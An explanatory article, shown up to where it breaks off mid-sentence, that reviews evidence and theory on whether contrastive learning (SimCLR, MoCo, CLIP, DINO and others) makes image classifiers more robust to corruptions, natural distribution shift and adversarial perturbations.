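# Does contrastive learning make classifiers more robust to distribution shift and adversarial inputs?

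## What is contrastive learning, and what counts as robustness?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on pairs of inputs so that related inputs get similar internal representations and unrelated inputs get dissimilar ones. The method became prominent in computer vision around 2020, largely because it can work without human labels, and researchers have since applied it to captioned images, audio, program code and malware.

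Robustness is a classifier's ability to stay accurate on inputs that differ from its training data. The inputs may differ because the world has changed since training, because a camera has blurred the picture, or because someone has altered a file to cause a mistake. Researchers have proposed contrastive learning as a remedy in all three cases. They disagree about whether it works, partly because of the experiments and partly because they use the words "contrastive" and "robust" differently.

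### From cross-entropy to the contrastive loss

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "rocking chair" or "payphone", or a program "malicious" or "harmless". It has two parts, an encoder and a classification layer. The encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called its embedding. In ResNet-50, a standard image network used in most of the image experiments, the list has 2,048 entries. The classification layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

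Ordinary supervised training uses labelled examples and the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and rises to 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the encoder and the classification layer together, in small steps, to reduce the average loss. The embeddings can take any arrangement that lets the classification layer separate the classes.

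Contrastive training sets the classification layer aside and puts the loss on the embeddings themselves. Take one input, the anchor. Pair it with one input that should count as alike (a positive pair) and with several that should count as different (negative pairs). The loss for that anchor is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two embeddings in the positive pair, and each s⁻ is the similarity for one negative pair. Σ adds up the terms for all the negative pairs. Similarity is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The logarithm is natural, and exp is the exponential function. The temperature, τ (tau), is a positive number that the experimenter sets.

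Suppose τ is 0.5, the positive pair has similarity 0.8, and two negative pairs have similarities 0.2 and 0. The three exponentials are exp(1.6) = 4.95, exp(0.4) = 1.49 and exp(0) = 1. The fraction is 4.95/7.45, or about 0.67, and the loss is about 0.41. If the positive pair's similarity rises to 1, the maximum, the loss falls to 0.29. If instead the first negative pair's similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the loss rises to 0.70.

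This loss is still cross-entropy, but the task is now to pick out the one positive sample from a set, as described in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the loss under the name InfoNCE. With two negatives, the network chooses among three samples, and the pairing determines which is correct. The loss is still widely used, according to *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), though versions of it differ in detail. For instance, *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a version that leaves the positive pair out of the denominator.

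A lower temperature τ gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the anchor, because each negative pushes on the anchor in proportion to exp(similarity/τ). At τ = 0.5, a negative with similarity 0.2 pushes about 1.5 times as hard as one with similarity 0, and at τ = 0.1 it pushes more than seven times as hard. In one set of tests in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), classifiers built on the trained encoder reached 64.4% accuracy with τ at 0.1, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

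### Where the pairs come from

The formula leaves open which inputs count as alike, and the main methods differ mostly in how they settle this.

Self-supervised contrastive learning makes its own positive pairs by altering one input twice. SimCLR, a version by Chen and colleagues, makes two copies of each image in a batch, randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring each copy. The two copies of one image form a positive pair, and every other copy in the batch is a negative. With 8,192 images in a batch, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives.

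The alterations, or augmentations, strongly affect what the network learns. Two crops of the same photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about objects; recolouring the crops prevents this. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of the recolouring from an eighth of its default to the full default, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered an ordinary supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. Contrastive models therefore often train on more heavily altered images than the supervised models researchers compare them with, so a difference in robustness could come from the alterations rather than the loss.

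SimCLR's projection head also bears on robustness. This small network sits between the loss and the embedding that the classifier later uses, and experimenters discard it after training. Chen and colleagues tested what information the head removes by training other small networks to predict how an image had been rotated. These networks were right 67.6% of the time when given the embedding from before the head and 25.6% of the time when given the head's output, where chance is 25%. The classifier therefore uses an embedding that retains information about alterations such as rotation, which the head largely removes.

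Comparing an anchor with thousands of negatives at once takes a lot of memory. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) had introduced a method called MoCo that avoids this problem. MoCo also uses altered copies of one image as positive pairs, but it takes its negatives from a queue of embeddings saved from earlier batches, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size. Saved embeddings become outdated as the encoder changes, so MoCo computes them with a second encoder that changes more slowly. At each step, the second encoder's weights keep 99.9% of their old value and take 0.1% from the main encoder.

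SimCLR and MoCo train without labels, so both sometimes push apart two images of the same kind of thing, called a false negative pair. How common these pairs are depends on the data. In a batch of 8,192 ImageNet images, about eight others share the anchor's class. With two views of each image, that makes roughly 16 false negatives among the anchor's 16,382 negatives. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, about one negative pair in ten is false.

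*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) adapts SimCLR's design, using labels to avoid treating images of the same class as negatives. An anchor's positives are its own altered copy and every image in the batch with the same label, while its negatives are only images from other classes. Because an anchor now has many positives, the loss has to combine them. Khosla and colleagues compared computing the logarithm for each positive pair and then averaging with averaging inside the logarithm. Averaging afterwards gave 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 67.4% for averaging inside. The method uses the same labels as cross-entropy training, so comparing the two is the cleanest test of what the contrastive loss itself contributes.

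CLIP, a model from OpenAI, pairs images with text. Its image encoder and text encoder map their inputs into a shared embedding space, and a positive pair is a picture from the internet with its original caption. OpenAI's introduction to the model, *CLIP*, describes the training task as finding the true caption of an image among 32,768 randomly sampled snippets of text. The loss is symmetric, so the model must also find the right image for each caption. After this training, CLIP can classify images without any further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. To sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, one embeds the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks whichever lies closer to the image, so the embedded phrases replace the classification layer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP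 reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. CLIP's considerable robustness need not come from the contrastive loss, because CLIP differs from SimCLR in its data (400 million images) and its use of language as well as in its pairs.

Some related methods use no negative pairs. If the only aim is to make positive pairs similar, an encoder can meet it perfectly by giving every input the same embedding, which is called collapse. Negative pairs prevent this by raising the loss. In the worked example, a collapsed encoder would have all three similarities at 1 and a loss of 1.10, compared with 0.41. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a method that avoided collapse without negative pairs. One network takes an altered copy of an image and predicts a second network's output on another copy. The second network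 is not trained directly; its weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Collapse remains possible in BYOL, and Grill and colleagues hypothesized why their runs never reached it but did not prove it.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, which also trains a "student" network to match the output of a slowly changing "teacher". DINO prevents collapse by adjusting the teacher's output in two ways. Subtracting a running average stops any one entry from dominating, and a low temperature stops the output from becoming uniform. Either adjustment alone would lead to the kind of collapse that the other prevents.

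Usage varies on whether BYOL and DINO count as contrastive. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) lists DINO as self-distillation rather than contrastive. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) puts both methods under "contrastive learning", whereas *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) keeps them separate because they create no false negative pairs. The titles of the last two papers seem to point to opposite conclusions, partly because the papers group models differently and partly because they mean different things by robustness.

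### From encoder to classifier

Contrastively trained encoders other than CLIP cannot classify anything without further training. Researchers usually test an encoder's quality with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on the frozen encoder's embeddings of labelled examples. Fine-tuning also updates the encoder itself on the labelled examples.

Linear probing and fine-tuning can give quite different results for the same encoder. Chen and colleagues compared a large SimCLR model with a supervised one of the same design, both trained first on ImageNet and then applied to a set of photographs of cars. With a linear probe, the supervised encoder scored 68.8% and SimCLR 60.0%. After fine-tuning, SimCLR was slightly ahead, 92.1% to 91.4%. Caron and colleagues noticed that both tests are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so they added a simpler one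 that needs no further training. It finds the labelled images whose embeddings are nearest to the new image's and classifies the new image by a vote over their labels.

The choice between a linear probe and fine-tuning matters more for robustness than for accuracy. A linear probe leaves the contrastive encoder unchanged, while fine-tuning alters it and may reduce whatever robustness it had. Even a linear probe can widen the gap between accuracy on the dataset it was trained on and accuracy on others. When OpenAI fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets chosen to test robustness did not improve. A claim that an encoder is robust therefore also depends on the classifier trained on top of it.

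### Ways in which inputs can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The experiments test three kinds of changed input, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A corruption is a change that damages an image but isn't chosen to target the model, such as blur, noise, fog or heavy compression. Researchers usually apply corruptions digitally to an existing test set, at several strengths. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* also uses the word for stranger changes, such as cutting every image into patches and rearranging them in the same order. It applies these changes to the training data in some experiments and to the test data in others.

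In a natural distribution shift, the test images are unmodified but come from a different source than the training images. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. ObjectNet shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from odd angles, ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-A is harder to classify as a natural shift because, although its images are ordinary photographs, it includes only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A shift that happens gradually over time, as with malware, is called concept drift.

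An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within set limits, to make a particular model err. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. A corruption such as random noise is unrelated to the model's weaknesses, while an attacker searches for the most damaging change allowed, so high accuracy under heavy random noise is only weak evidence of robustness to even a slight attack.

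In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see how far robustness to one kind of change carries over to another. Robustness to computer-made changes, including corruptions and adversarial examples, predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. Good results on blurred test images are therefore not enough to show that a model will do well on new photographs.

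### Attacks and their limits

Three attacks recur in the experiments on images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount in a single step, in whichever direction would increase the model's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and moves any value that passes the limit back to it. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and one attack that uses only the model's outputs.

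The limit on the attacker's changes matters as much as the attack. Image files store each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Papers call this an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit instead caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change. Results under the two kinds of limit are not comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

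Some limits are tiny. Gupta and colleagues tested their ImageNet models at values as low as 0.25/255, a quarter of one colour step. Saving the altered image in an ordinary file, which stores colours as whole numbers, would erase most of such a change. Results at this limit are therefore useful for measuring how sensitive a model is, but they provide little evidence about whether a real attacker could exploit that sensitivity. They also vary widely with the choice of attack. At this limit, the accuracy of an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% on unaltered images to 38.2% under FGSM, 28.2% under PGD and 16.2% under AutoAttack.

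### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For corruptions and natural shifts, the equivalent is accuracy on the changed data. These measures estimate how often the classifier will be right in practice. But robust accuracy can overstate robustness if the attack is weak, since failing to find a harmful change does not prove that none exists. It also favours models that were more accurate to begin with.

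Relative drop corrects for that by dividing the accuracy lost on changed inputs by the accuracy on clean ones. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a relative drop of 25%. Gupta and colleagues use this measure, and so does *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*. Its weakness is clearest in the extreme case of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which has a relative drop of zero.

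Two of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, both vision transformers (a newer type of image network), rank differently on robust accuracy and relative drop. Under PGD at the quarter-step limit, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 81.07% to 59.57%, and the DINO model's from 77.99% to 57.95%. The supervised model has the higher robust accuracy, but DINO has the smaller relative drop, 25.7% against 26.5%. The margins are thin, and the order also changes with the attack and its limit. Under AutoAttack at the same limit, DINO leads on both measures, with robust accuracy of 51.46% against 46.99%. Under PGD at a limit of 1/255, the supervised model leads on both, with 27.53% against 14.14%.

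For natural shifts Taori and colleagues proposed a third measure, effective robustness. It starts from a regularity. Plot many ordinary ImageNet models with their ImageNet accuracy on one axis and their accuracy on a shifted test set on the other, and for most shifts the points fall close to a line once both axes are suitably stretched. Better models do better on shifted data too, and predictably so. An improvement on shifted data may then reflect nothing more than a better model overall. Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

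effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is the fitted curve, which gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary model with a given acc₁.

CLIP is the best-known case. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6 (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*). If an ordinary model and a CLIP model both score 75% on ImageNet, the ordinary model scores 63% on ImageNetV2, so β(75) is 63. The CLIP model scores 69%, so its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points.

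The subtraction is that simple only because the two models start level. Ordinary models lose fewer points as they approach 100%, because they have fewer errors left to make. Add to the example a hypothetical ordinary model with 90% on ImageNet, and suppose that the fitted curve puts it at 84% on ImageNetV2:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Relative drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
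| Ordinary | 75% | 63% | 16% | 0 |
| CLIP | 75% | 69% | 8% | 6 points |
| Stronger ordinary | 90% | 84% | 7% | 0 |

The stronger ordinary model, at 90%, has higher shifted accuracy than CLIP and a slightly smaller relative drop, so it is the better choice for deployment. CLIP is ahead only on effective robustness, shown in the last column. That is the relevant measure of whether a training method makes models less sensitive to a shift, because the ordinary model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is no higher than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

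Effective robustness is a useful measure only if the fitted curve predicts accuracy under shift well. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) places two CLIP models above the line on all the natural shifts it plots. But it shows that the line predicts poorly at low accuracies for some test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so an effective robustness figure for a weak model on those sets means little.

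Positive effective robustness doesn't guarantee a better classifier either. Taori and colleagues took models trained to resist adversarial examples and tested them on video, scoring each model on the frame it handled worst in each group of near-identical neighbouring frames. On one of the two video sets, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training, because the training had reduced their ordinary accuracy so much.

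## Why might contrastive learning make a classifier more robust?

Contrastive learning might make a classifier more robust in three ways. First, an encoder trained to ignore augmentations may also ignore similar changes in the images it receives after deployment. Second, a loss that pulls positive pairs together and pushes other pairs apart may leave wide gaps between classes. Third, augmentations may link images from different sources, so that a classifier trained on one source also works on another. There is some evidence for these mechanisms under natural distribution shift, but they offer little protection against an adversary who searches for the most damaging change.

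### Ignoring the changes seen in training

If training recolours images at random, an encoder that ignores colour gets a lower contrastive loss, and it may also ignore changes in lighting. Cross-entropy training often uses altered copies of images too, but it only requires the classifier to label each copy correctly, so the copies' embeddings can differ considerably.

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, checked whether this happens. They trained three MoCo encoders on ImageNet: one with the standard augmentations, one with only crops and flips, and one with only colour changes and blur. They then compared the embeddings of original and altered images. When an image was converted to greyscale, the cosine similarity was 0.96 for the standard MoCo encoder and 0.81 for a supervised network. When its brightness was changed, the similarities were 0.77 and 0.54.

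Some of this carried over to real changes. For photographs of one object from different viewpoints, the standard encoder's similarity was 0.77 and the supervised network's was 0.64. The encoder trained only on crops and flips reached 0.88, but its similarity under greyscale conversion was 0.65, well below the supervised network's. The encoder trained on colour changes and blur scored 1.00 for greyscale but 0.09 for rotation. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. On pairs of sharp and blurred photographs, an untrained network scored 0.91 and the standard MoCo encoder scored 0.90.

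Any robustness gained from augmentations may depend on how closely the corruptions resemble them. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that, in supervised networks, an augmentation helps mainly against corruptions that look like it, even when the two use different operations. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur and helps against it. They then built a new set of corruptions that looked unlike the standard ones but were about equally hard for an ordinary model. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, cut the error from 58.1% to 49.3% on the standard corruptions but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new ones. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, kept more of its benefit, cutting the error on CIFAR-10 from 27.0% to 11.1%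 on the standard corruptions and from 27.1% to 16.0% on the new ones.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result about contrastive learning in *ArCL*. Their bound on a classifier's error applies to the augmented training data, so good results on new data depend on how closely that data resembles the augmented data. If the training images are grey digits and the new ones are red, randomly recolouring the images during training should help a great deal.

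If the invariance argument is right, contrastive learning should therefore improve robustness mainly to changes that resemble the augmentations. A supervised model trained with the same augmentations might also become more robust to those changes.

### Compact, well-separated classes

The geometric argument starts from what the loss does to the embeddings as a whole. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, consider encoders whose embeddings all have length 1, so that they lie on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions. They define two quantities, both better when lower:

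alignment loss = E ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖²

uniformity loss = log E exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)

Here f is the encoder, E is an average, x and x⁺ form a positive pair, x and y are independent inputs, and t is a positive constant. Wang and Isola also allow powers other than 2 in the alignment loss. Alignment measures how close together the embeddings of positive pairs are. Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere, because pairs that are close together contribute most to the average. With t = 2, a pair of identical embeddings contributes 1 and a pair of opposite ones contributes about 0.0003.

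Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss splits into two parts that correspond to these aims. As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(x⁺) ] + Eₓ[ log E_y[ exp( f(x)·f(y)/τ ) ] ]

where the dot is cosine similarity. The first part is lowest when both members of every positive pair have the same embedding. The second is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if the encoder can achieve that. For finite M, the gap from this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M. No encoder can be perfect on both counts with a finite set of images, since perfect alignment puts all copies of an image at one point and a finite number of points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

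If each class occupies a small cap on the sphere, a plane can cut that cap off from everything else, so a linear probe can separate the classes. If the gaps between the caps are also wide, an embedding has to move a long way before its predicted label changes.

Contrastive learning spreads representations out uniformly without regard to class, so it also pushes apart false negative pairs, which are images of the same class treated as negatives. Gupta and colleagues argue that this makes contrastive models more sensitive to attack. Images of one class form a compact cluster only if their augmented versions overlap enough.

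Supervised contrastive learning avoids this problem by using labels. Its ideal arrangement puts each class at a single point and the points as far apart as possible, forming a regular simplex. With ten classes, the angle between any two class means is then about 96 degrees (a cosine similarity of −1/9). But cross-entropy training can produce the same shape. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports simplex arrangements, of varying quality, in a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. So the simplex alone is no reason to expect supervised contrastive learning to be more robust than cross-entropy.

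A more basic difficulty is that the gap between classes is in the embedding space, while an attacker changes pixels. Suppose an embedding must move at least a distance m to cross the decision boundary, and a change to the input moves the embedding at most K times as far. Then no input change smaller than m/K can alter the classifier's answer. If m = 0.5, this rules out attacks smaller than 0.5 when K is 1, but only those smaller than 0.005 when K is 100. The contrastive loss may increase m, but it doesn't limit K.

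Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether compact, well-separated classes protect a network. They trained networks with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the embeddings of each class had gathered near their own corner of a simplex. They then attacked the training images using PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class, it moved the embeddings almost exactly onto that class's mean, despite the very wide gaps between classes.

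Adversarially trained networks also formed a simplex, and their attacked training images stayed near the correct corners, although with more spread. TRADES, another method for training robust networks, produced much less of this structure. The networks that formed a simplex had the geometry that the argument relies on, although they were not trained contrastively. This geometry does not guarantee robustness, and the TRADES result suggests that robustness does not require it.

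### Links between domains

The third argument concerns how a classifier trained on one domain, such as sketches, could also work on another, such as photographs. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) argue in *Connect, Not Collapse* that contrastive learning helps by arranging the classes in the same way within each domain, while keeping the domains apart. This differs from the common approach of training an encoder to make the domains indistinguishable.

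Their simplest example has four inputs: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels, but the encoder trains on all four. Strong augmentations can blur the differences between them. A crop may keep only 8% of an image and lose the object's identity, and removing colour can make a photo look more like a sketch. Shen and colleagues link every two inputs by the probability that both come up as altered copies of the same original. There are four such probabilities:

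- ρ for the same class and domain
- α for the same class in different domains
- β for different classes in the same domain
- γ for different classes in different domains

Suppose these four numbers are in the ratio 10 : 4 : 3 : 1. For a version of the contrastive loss that can be solved exactly, four patterns determine the best encoder. Each pattern's strength is an eigenvalue of the matrix of links. Here, that eigenvalue is a sum of the four numbers, with plus or minus signs that depend on the pattern.

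| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ = 18 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ = 10 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ − α + β − γ = 8 |
| Class, reversed in photos | + | − | − | + | ρ − α − β + γ = 4 |

If embeddings have three entries, the encoder keeps the three strongest patterns and drops the weakest. The constant and domain entries are the same for both sketches, so a classifier trained on the sketches uses the class entry, which also gives the right answer for the photos. If α and γ are swapped, an augmentation is more likely to link a clock sketch with a butterfly photo than with a clock photo. The class pattern's strength falls to 4 and the reversed pattern's rises to 10, so the encoder keeps the reversed pattern instead of the class pattern, and the classifier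 gets every photo wrong.

Shen and colleagues extend this to many classes and random links. If ρ exceeds α and β, and both exceed γ, a linear classifier trained on one domain has low error on the other once there are enough images. The larger the gap between γ and the smaller of α and β, the fewer images this takes.

Their experiments fit the account fairly well. On DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, they used SwAV, a relative of SimCLR that compares images through clusters of embeddings. A classifier could tell the domain from SwAV's embeddings with only 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN, a method that trains the encoder to hide the domain. Yet accuracy on the new domain was similar, at 44.9% for SwAV and 45.8% for DANN with the same augmentations. Supervised training with those augmentations reached only 37.7%, but it did not use the unlabelled images from the new domain,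 so SwAV's lead over it cannot be attributed to the contrastive loss alone.

Removing links between the domains is a better test of the mechanism. Shen and colleagues did this on Living-17, a dataset derived from ImageNet, by training only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, since these should connect the domains least. Accuracy on the new domain was 4% to 16% lower than after training on random subsets of the same size. They also predicted SwAV's accuracy on DomainNet from α/γ and β/γ, and the predictions explained 78% of the variation. This evidence is weaker because they fitted two parameters to only 12 pairs of domains.

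The main restriction is that the encoder must train on unlabelled images from the domain where the classifier will work. This suits a known change, such as a move from photographs to sketches, better than an unexpected one. Shen and colleagues also call their model highly stylised and note that contrastive training does poorly on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera images. The theorem does not cover attacks, because it limits the average error on data from the new domain, while an attacker makes images that are unlikely to appear in that data.

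### Random changes and chosen changes

The main theoretical limit on all three arguments is that contrastive training reduces the average loss over randomly sampled augmentations, whereas an attacker picks the worst change allowed. A linear classifier shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose a classifier gives an input of d numbers the score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and chooses the label by whether the score is positive. Let each weight be 1/√d or −1/√d, so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each input number may change by at most ε.

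If every number moves up or down by ε at random, the effects mostly cancel. Each one adds ε²/d to the variance of the score, for a total of ε², so the score typically moves by about ε. If an attacker instead moves every number in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects all add up, and the score moves by d × ε/√d = ε√d. The attacker's change therefore moves the score about √d times as far as random noise of the same size typically does. This ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

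At a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, random noise typically moves the CIFAR score by 0.031, while noise chosen by an attacker moves it by 1.74. If an image's score is 0.5 from the boundary, random noise would have to move it about 16 times as far as usual to change the label, but an attacker could change the label with a limit of only 2.3/255.

The ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is largest when the weights are all equal in size and falls to 1 when only one is nonzero. Although deep networks are not linear, they are often close enough over small input changes for this reasoning to apply, which is why FGSM can succeed in a single step.

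By the same calculation, a contrastive encoder trained with random noise as its augmentation could have a very small alignment loss and still be easy to fool. If the encoder's output were this score, the noise would change it by a squared distance of ε² on average, while the attacker would change it by dε², which is 3,072 times as much for a CIFAR image. Crops and recolouring change an image by much more than 8/255, but rarely in the attacker's direction.

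### Training on the worst of several views

Averaging can hide large errors even without an attacker. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, in which the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive. The augmentation multiplies x₂ by a random number, usually between −2 and 2. An encoder that outputs x₁ + 0.05x₂ has an alignment loss of only 0.005, because the second term is usually tiny. But if x₂ is multiplied by 20, the two terms have equal weight and the classifier is wrong a quarter of the time. The augmentation can produce a multiplier of 20, but so rarely that it hardly affects the average.

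Zhao and colleagues' remedy, ArCL, changes how training chooses positive pairs. For each image it makes m altered copies, or views, finds the two whose embeddings are least similar, and uses those as the positive pair. The negatives stay as they were. The aim is to approximate

E [ max over A, A′ of ‖f(A(x)) − f(A′(x))‖² ]

where A and A′ are any two permitted transformations. If this quantity is small, a linear classifier on the encoder must perform about equally well under all of them.

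ArCL uses more views of each image than SimCLR, so Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of SimCLR that averaged over the same number of views as ArCL. With four views on CIFAR-10, this control raised SimCLR's accuracy on unaltered images from 88.8% to 90.0%, close to ArCL's 90.2%. On cropped images, SimCLR and the control both scored 86.3%, while ArCL reached 88.1%, so choosing the worst pair helped somewhat. The gains were modest, though, and cropping was among the training augmentations. Zhao and colleagues also trained a new linear classifier on each altered dataset, so the experiment shows that the embeddings are more adaptable but doesn't show that a fixed classifier would stay accurate.

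The theory makes strong assumptions. Each transformation must be describable by a small number of parameters, d_A, and random sampling must have a reasonable chance of reaching every region of possible transformations. The encoder and the transformations must also be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the input can cause only a proportionately small change in the output. Under these assumptions, the error from checking m views instead of all of them shrinks roughly as m^(−1/d_A).

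That rate is fast when d_A is small. Halving the error takes about twice as many views if one number describes the transformation, and 16 times as many if four do. An attacker who can change every value in a CIFAR image separately has 3,072 numbers to choose, so halving the error would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many views. Sampling therefore can't replace the gradient-based search that adversarial contrastive methods use to make their views. Zhao and colleagues intend ArCL for distribution shift rather than attacks.

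### A bound on the cost of shift

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, estimate how much a shift can cost without assuming that training includes the new domain. They analyse a simple classifier that represents each class by the mean of its embeddings. For tasks with two classes, their bound has the form

loss after shift ≤ (contrastive loss − q)/(1 − q) + sampling error + 2LRs

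Here q is the probability that two randomly drawn classes are the same, which accounts for false negative pairs. L is the maximum rate at which the classification loss changes with the score, R is the largest norm (vector length) of any embedding, and s is the largest distance any class mean moves. If L and R are 1 and no class mean moves by more than 0.1, the shift adds at most 0.2 to the bound. Because R is a norm, adding entries to the embeddings does not in itself raise the penalty.

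Alvandi and Rezaei print the last term with a minus sign, which would mean that a larger shift improves the guarantee. The term in their derivation can be positive or negative, so a safe bound has to add its largest possible size. Adding it also matches their description of the term as a penalty.

In their tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell steadily as the class means moved further. The results are less consistent on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The measured shift across these four domains ranges from 3.43 to 7.72. As it rises, the accuracy of a linear classifier on self-supervised embeddings falls from 81.5% to 66.4% on two-class tasks. On the full seven-class task, however, accuracy is highest on cartoons (50.0%), which have the second-largest shift, and only 31.3% on photographs.

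The assumptions exclude many of the shifts that matter in practice. The bound takes the class means from the new data but draws the test inputs from the old data, so it does not cover a classifier tested on changed inputs. It also misses changes that do not move the means. If half of a class's embeddings move one way and half move equally far the other way, s is zero, yet many of those inputs could cross a boundary. Positive pairs must be independent examples of the same class, so two crops of one photograph do not qualify. Class frequencies must also stay the same. New classes are allowed, but the bound loosens as their distance from any weighted average of the old class means grows.

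Attacks can make s so large that the bound is no longer useful. In Su and colleagues' targeted attacks, embeddings moved almost all the way to another class's mean. If ten class means have length 1 and sit at the corners of a simplex, they are about 1.5 apart. With L and R equal to 1, the penalty for such a move is about 3, but a classifier that gives every class the same score has a hinge loss of only 1. The hinge loss is one of the losses that Alvandi and Rezaei consider.

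## Do contrastively trained image models cope better with corrupted or shifted images?

Contrastively trained models usually lose a smaller share of their accuracy on corrupted images than supervised models do. Results are more mixed on images from a new source, where a better supervised training recipe can matter as much as switching to contrastive learning. This holds for encoders trained without captions, either on images alone or on images with class labels.

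### Altering images after pre-training

The widest comparison, in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, has one test on altered datasets and another with altered pre-training images.

For the test on altered datasets, the researchers downloaded eleven ResNet-50 encoders already trained on ImageNet. Two were supervised, and nine came from seven methods that the researchers count as contrastive: SimCLR-v2, MoCo-v2, BYOL, SwAV, SimSiam (similar to BYOL, but without the slowly changing second network), Barlow Twins (which discourages the entries of an embedding from duplicating one another) and DeepCluster-v2 (which, like SwAV, groups embeddings into clusters). The researchers froze each encoder and classified images by a vote among the nearest labelled images. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, a collection of car photographs and a collection of aircraft photographs.

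They altered each dataset in three ways, with two settings for each. Gamma distortion changes the brightness of every pixel by the rule

new value = 255 × (old value/255)^γ

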